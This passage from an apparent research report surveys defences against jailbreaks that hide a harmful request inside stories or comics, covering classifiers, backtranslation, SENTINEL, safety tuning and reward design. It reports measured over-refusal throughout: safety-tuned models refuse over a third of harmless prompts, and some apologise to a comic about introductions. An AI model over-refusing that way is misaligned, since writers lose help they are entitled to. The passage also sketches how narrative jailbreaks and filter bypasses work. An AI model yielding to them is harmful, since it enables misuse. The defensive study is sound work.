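The final system uses much less computing, adding about 1% by Anthropic's estimate. The evidence that it is also more robust is weaker than the rates suggest. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four serious jailbreaks, so finding two could easily be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. The refusal figures are more reliable. Because they include any genuine misuse, the final system's false alarms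 can be at most 0.05% of traffic, or one query in 2,000.

These results do not apply directly to NarrativeAttack. The classifiers target a narrow range of weapons, whereas AdvBench and HarmBench also cover harassment, misinformation and ordinary crime, where harmful and harmless answers are harder to tell apart. The harmful content may also be in a picture the model draws, which a text filter would miss. A filter that checks an answer as it appears may stop it only after the user has read the first part.

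A first check that uses little compute is a good idea only if it misses very little. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) put a small language model in front of a slow but accurate filter for security alerts. The typical delay fell from about 14 seconds to 0.18, but the share of attacks caught fell from 94.5% to 58.0%, because the small model let many attacks through and nothing checked them again. Anthropic's probe has the advantage of using the protected model's own activations, and Anthropic can set it to send far more traffic for further checking than it expects to block.

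### Inferring the request from the answer

A filter can also infer the request from the answer and judge that inferred request. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) calls this defence backtranslation and uses it as one of its test conditions. The target model drafts an answer, and a model infers what instruction could have produced it. If the inferred request is harmful, the system withholds the draft. Mia and colleagues group this with defences in which a model evaluates itself.

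In theory, backtranslation suits hidden-event stories well. It makes an implied request explicit, and Fu and colleagues found that models refuse explicit requests far more reliably than implied ones. It also removes the scenes, the guessing game and the sample answer, which the second model doesn't need.

Davis and colleagues note that their reconstruction game for scoring jailbreaks resembles backtranslation, and their results suggest how backtranslation might fail as a defence, since many full answers did not reveal the original request. A defence has an easier task than a scoring method, because it only has to recover *some* harmful request, not the attacker's original one. But a refusal that repeats the question could cause a false alarm unless the system ignores quoted text. Backtranslation is also slow, because the system has to wait for a substantial draft and then run at least one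 more model.

SENTINEL, from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, does something similar without writing out a new request. It cuts the prompt and the partly written answer into short overlapping passages and looks for those that match in meaning. With weights *p* on the prompt's passages and *q* on the answer's, it solves

$$\min_{p,q}\; p^{\top}D_{xy}\,q-\alpha\left(p^{\top}D_{xx}\,p+q^{\top}D_{yy}\,q\right)$$

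where each *D* holds the distances in meaning between passages. The first term favours passages of the prompt that resemble the answer, and the term in brackets stops all the weight from settling on one phrase. SENTINEL keeps the matching text and discards the rest, which should remove most of the disguise. It then measures how strongly the remaining text activates the model's internal signal for refusal, and stops the answer if the signal is too strong.

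On Vicuna 7B, SENTINEL cut the success rate of PAIR from 67.33% to 7.33%. It also raised the rate of wrong refusals from 0.53% to 2.05% for everyday questions and from 5.34% to 20.76% for harmless questions that sound risky. Across the four models that Chen and colleagues tested, refusals of the risky-sounding questions rose by 15 to 23 percentage points, which is a serious drawback for an application where people write thrillers.

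Chen and colleagues did not test hidden-event stories either. NarrativeAttack's last turn contains the original request, so SENTINEL could match the answer with it. If a story only implied the request, the prompt might contain no good match, and the decision would depend mostly on the text of the answer.

### How strict to make a filter

A stricter filter threshold misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that these filters have a "safety margin". They deliberately block requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the threshold still reaches nothing dangerous. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique over 99% of the time but also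 flags more harmless coding and debugging. The 99% applies to one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

Anthropic lists debugging, security training and questions about historical vulnerabilities among the uses the filters should allow, but accepts that the margin will sometimes catch them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once triggered a filter. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That upper limit is 100 times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, although a session can contain many queries and the filters cover different dangers.

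For stories, the same margin would catch crime novels, war films and murder mysteries, which routinely show the moments before and after something terrible. The response to a flag therefore matters as much as the threshold. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a novelist flagged by mistake would still get help with the scene.

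## Training a model to judge the inferred aim without refusing harmless fiction

Besides using a filter to block some inputs and outputs, a developer can change how the model itself decides what to answer. Ideally, the model would consider what its answer gives the reader, whatever story surrounds the request. It would write a murder scene without a working recipe for the poison, summarise a grim plot, and infer a harmless event missing from a story, such as a dog eating a cake.

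A defence can fail by allowing harmful answers or by over-refusing, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Testers have to measure both, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect safety ratio.

### OpenAI's rules on fiction

Nobody can call a refusal right or wrong without a rule about what the model should have done. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, makes the effect of a fictional setting depend on the kind of content:

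| Content | What the context changes |
|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Nothing, because the ban includes fiction |
| Detailed, actionable steps for causing harm | Nothing, even for historical or informational questions |
| Extreme gore and erotica | An artistic context can make them acceptable |
| Hateful or extremist material | The model may discuss it critically or factually but may not endorse it |

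A thriller can be gory, but it can't include usable instructions for making a drug. The model doesn't have to work out whether the user is a novelist, because the instructions are not allowed either way.

Another rule allows the model to translate, summarise or reformat harmful text that the user supplies, because the user already has it. But the model "should not create or infer missing parts" of that text, which is what a harmful hidden-event story relies on it to do. The rule applies only to disallowed material, so the model can still infer what happened to the cake.

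The same rule makes the results harder to interpret for Bisconti and colleagues' cyberpunk tales, which contain a whole harmful procedure. OpenAI's rules might allow a bare summary of the procedure but not an answer that adds or corrects a step. A judge that labels both unsafe may therefore count some permitted answers as jailbreaks.

Whether a model should answer can depend on the user's intent as well as the content of the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate it for someone who simply asks, but should refuse someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy, even though the answer is the same. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intentions and help. It should not question the user to decide whether to refuse.

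That default protects novelists, whose characters often want terrible things, but it also helps an attacker who can hide an aim inside a plot. Defenses against hidden-event stories therefore probably have to rely mainly on the ban on actionable steps, because it applies even when the model has misjudged the user.

These rules are partly a target, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that they are not a claim that its models already follow them perfectly. The rules also change, so a tester who scores answers against them should record which version they used. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update of August 18, 2026, and the listed changes concern matters such as teenagers and false premises but do not mention fiction.

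### SafePATH and STAR-1

Fu and colleagues ran the fragment test on two safety-tuned models, SafePATH and STAR-1, which are both versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model. SafePATH targets the early part of the model's reasoning, and STAR-1 uses only about 1,000 training examples. The researchers also tested the original model and measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look risky.

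| Model | Safety ratio, explicit requests | Safety ratio, inferred aims | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

The two trained versions look equally good on explicit requests, but SafePATH is much safer than STAR-1 when the aim must be inferred. Both refuse more than a third of the harmless prompts, which would make either a poor assistant for almost anyone.

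How much of the gain comes from better judgement, and how much from refusing more of everything? For a rough answer, imagine adding refusals at random to the original model until it refuses as many harmless prompts as the trained version does. If the original model has safety ratio *S*₀ and over-refusal rate *o*₀, and the trained version has over-refusal rate *o*₁, the random refusals alone would give a safety ratio of

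$$S_{\text{random}}=1-(1-S_0)\,\frac{1-o_1}{1-o_0}$$

This comes to 61% for SafePATH and 57% for STAR-1. SafePATH's actual result of 82.3% is well above that, so the training seems to have taught the model something about which requests to refuse. STAR-1's actual result of 55.0% is slightly below its 57%, so on inferred aims it did no better than a model that refuses at random.

The comparison is a little unfair to STAR-1 because XSTest prompts are written to look risky, while the fragment inputs end in a neutral question. A model that reacts to alarming words would therefore refuse more of the XSTest prompts. But if that explains STAR-1's refusals, the model has mostly learned to react to wording, and a hidden-event story can avoid alarming words.

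The original model was safer on the fragment sets with a missing link (47.5%) than on the simplest two-fragment sets (29.0%). Perhaps this small model often failed to fill in the link and so could not give a full answer, in which case that safety would disappear as the model became more capable.

XSTest consists of short prompts and not stories, so the over-refusal figures may be too high or too low for crime fiction.

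### A reminder to consider harm

Fu and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no training. In the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), they asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before answering. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, each at three text lengths.

| Model | Inferred aims, no reminder | Inferred aims, reminder | Harmless refused, no reminder | Harmless refused, reminder |
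|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The first two columns of figures are safety ratios. Random refusals cannot explain the large gains, because by the formula above they would have raised GPT-5.2's ratio only to about 80% and GPT-oss-20b's to about 70%. GPT-4.1's refusals fell from ten to five out of 300 answers, which could easily be chance.

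These models could probably already recognise many of the aims but did not check for them, since a single added instruction could hardly have taught them to recognise harm. Bin Safi's result with unusual scripts also suggests this, because models generally refused more often after writing out what a request meant.

The reminder may be less effective against NarrativeAttack, which includes a game to complete and usually a harmful sample answer. These could outweigh the reminder, while the fragment inputs contain nothing that pushes the model to comply. The over-refusal figures are also minimums, because Fu and colleagues counted only complete refusals, which would miss a response that gives a novelist a vague scene and a lecture.

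### AdaShield, Attack-as-Defense and self-reflection

ComicJailbreak offers a closer test, because Tan and colleagues put harmful and harmless goals into the same comics. They tried three defences that work while the model is in use:

- AdaShield puts a fixed instruction before the prompt. It tells the model to examine the image and text step by step and to refuse if it finds harmful intent.
- Attack-as-Defense alters the image itself in a way meant to trigger the model's caution, and adds written safety instructions.
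- Self-reflection lets the model answer first. A second prompt asks whether the answer was harmful, and a third asks for a safe rewrite.

The researchers split self-reflection into two prompts, one for the judgement and one for the rewrite. In early trials with a single prompt, smaller models could recognise that an answer was harmful but tended to repeat it.

AdaShield and Attack-as-Defense reduced harmful answers on most models. On both large Qwen3-VL models, the share of goals for which any comic worked fell to less than a fifth of its original value. The Gemini models remained much easier to attack, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most vulnerable even with a defence.

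The defenses also made models refuse far more harmless requests. On five models, the share of harmless goals that the model refused in at least one comic rose by more than 80 percentage points. (The paper gives the increase as "80%", but two of the five had refused none of these goals before, so it must mean points.) Several smaller models answered "I am sorry" to a comic about how to introduce yourself. Attack-as-Defense seems slightly better than AdaShield, since it often let through fewer harmful answers and generally refused fewer harmless requests.

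AdaShield and Fu and colleagues' reminder both instruct the model to look for harm, but their side effects were very different. AdaShield tells the model to refuse when it detects harm, while the reminder asks it to consider harm before responding. That difference in wording may matter, but the choice of models may matter more. All five models that became so much more cautious are open, and four of them have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Running both instructions on the same model would settle whether the wording or the choice of models matters more.

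For self-reflection, Tan and colleagues give exact figures for three small models. A goal again counts if any of its comics produced the result.

| Model | Harmful goals answered, no defence | With self-reflection | Harmless goals refused, no defence | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.0% | 13.5% | 0% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 86.0% | 54.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
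| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.0% | 68.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The paper describes self-reflection as a mild defence with minimal effect on harmless requests. That description fits Qwen2.5-VL, but on Gemma the defence was strong and had a large effect on harmless requests.

Gemma's 54% is partly due to the counting rule, which counts a goal as refused if the model refuses any one of up to five comics. In the individual formats, it refused between 10% and 32% of harmless goals. With the comics about writing an article, harmful answers fell from 75.5% to 10.5% while refusals of harmless goals rose from zero to 14%, a tradeoff many developers would at least consider.

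Some of those answers may have been wrongly counted as refusals, because the study's list of refusal phrases includes single words such as "sorry", "unable" and "illegal". A rewrite that opens by apologising for the first draft would count as a refusal, and so would a crime story that opens with a detective saying sorry to a widow. Having a person or a judge model read the answers would be a better way to measure over-refusal of fiction.

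Putting a request in a story can make a model refuse more or less often, so a developer can't assume that fiction always reduces refusals. Without any defence, Llama 3.2 Vision refused at least one version of 8% of the harmless goals when they were stated alone, 29% when they were put in a written story, and 13% when they were put in a comic. For Gemma, the figures were 28%, 8% and zero.

### Training on the content of the answer

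Conventional refusal training teaches the model to judge the prompt. This works poorly against a hidden-event story because the scenes in the prompt look harmless. Making the model more suspicious of prompts tends to make it refuse harmless ones too, as happened with AdaShield.

The alternative is to train on what the answer contains. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a grader scores each one for how useful it is and how much harm it would enable. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In a simple version, an answer *a* earns

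$$\text{reward}(a)=\begin{cases}\text{usefulness}(a) & \text{if } \text{harm}(a)\le h\\ -c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *h* is the most harm the developer will accept and *c* is the penalty for exceeding it. A refusal is harmless but useless, so it earns about zero. It beats a harmful answer and loses to a safe, helpful one.

This encourages the model to give a partial answer. When asked for a poisoning scene, it can earn a high reward for writing the fear, the motive and the aftermath, as long as it leaves out a usable method. OpenAI's rules include a similar compromise, in which the model declines to explain how to build a bomb but offers to discuss how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields.

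The grader can ignore the story, as a filter on the answer can, and it should also ignore disclaimers. Tan and colleagues noticed that when Gemma 3 12B received a story in words, it often mentioned possible harm but still wrote the harmful content and added a warning at the end.

Fu and colleagues mention adversarial safety training, which uses attacks as training examples, among the defences they did not test. The case for content-based training against hidden-event stories therefore rests on reasoning about its design, and it depends on getting several things right.

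The training set needs harmless stories in the same form as the attacks, with the same kind of gap and the same final question, and the model should lose reward for refusing them. If every story in the set is an attack, the model can avoid all penalties by refusing every story. The developer should also leave some forms out of training, to check whether what the model learned from comics, say, also works on written scenes.

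The model also learns from the grader's mistakes. If the grader had the false positive rate that Tan and colleagues' audit found for harmless prompts, it would punish nearly a quarter of the good answers and teach the model to over-refuse. Before training with it, developers should therefore test the grader on crime scenes and plot summaries that people have labelled.

Finally, an answer's content doesn't always show whether the model should give it. The volume of a sphere, for example, is a problem only when the user's aim is harmful, so the model still has to infer the aim. Training could reward it for working out, before it answers, what request the story implies. The reminder experiment suggests that this would help.

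But the reasoning can itself contain harmful material. Tan and colleagues read a handful of reasoning traces from a small Qwen model and found a few in which it wrote harmful details before trying to tone down its final answer. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is. If users can see the reasoning, the grader should score it along with the answer.

### Comparing defences on paired stories

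A fair comparison pairs each harmful story from a restricted test set with a harmless one in the same form. The harmless stories should cover requests to write a crime scene, summarise a dark plot, and infer an innocent missing event, because a defence might allow the cake story and still refuse every murder mystery.

1. Before running anything, decide how many harmless refusals are acceptable. The limit can be higher for weapons than for insults.
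2. Run every defence, and the model with no defence, on the same pairs with the same number of attempts. If a defence has an adjustable threshold, try several settings.
3. Count a pair as correct only if the model withholds the harmful content and also gives a proper answer to the harmless story. A model that refuses everything scores zero on this measure, and so does one that answers everything.
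4. Drop any defence that another one beats on both harmful answers and harmless refusals.
5. Choose among the rest according to how common harmful stories are in real use and how much damage they could do.

The numbers below are invented, for a test with 200 pairs.

| Defence | Harmful stories answered | Harmless stories refused | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2% | 39% |
| A | 8% | 50% | 47% |
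| B | 30% | 4% | 68% |
| C | 34% | 10% | 60% |

Defence C drops out because B is better on both counts. Defence A allows the fewest harmful answers but refuses half of the harmless stories. To choose between A and B, let *π* be the share of story conversations that are harmful. For each extra harmful answer that A prevents, the number of extra harmless stories it refuses is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(0.50-0.04)}{\pi\,(0.30-0.08)}$$

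If one story in 1,000 is harmful, A refuses about 2,100 more harmless stories for each harmful answer it prevents. If one in ten is harmful, as might happen on an account already under suspicion, it refuses about 19 more. Refusing 2,100 harmless stories could be justified to keep someone from getting a biological weapon, but hardly to prevent a nasty joke. The developer may therefore want to use A for a few dangerous subjects and B for everything else.

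With 200 pairs, the 95% interval for B's 4% runs from about 2% to 8%. A tester can narrow it by adding many more harmless stories, which are safe to write and share. For the harmful half, someone who knows how the defence works should also try to get around it, since a defence that stops only older stories will look better in the test than it is.

The same pairing helps readers interpret a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. A low jailbreak rate is evidence about hidden-event stories only if some of the tests left out the harmful event, and it is reassuring only if the model also answered harmless stories told in the same way.
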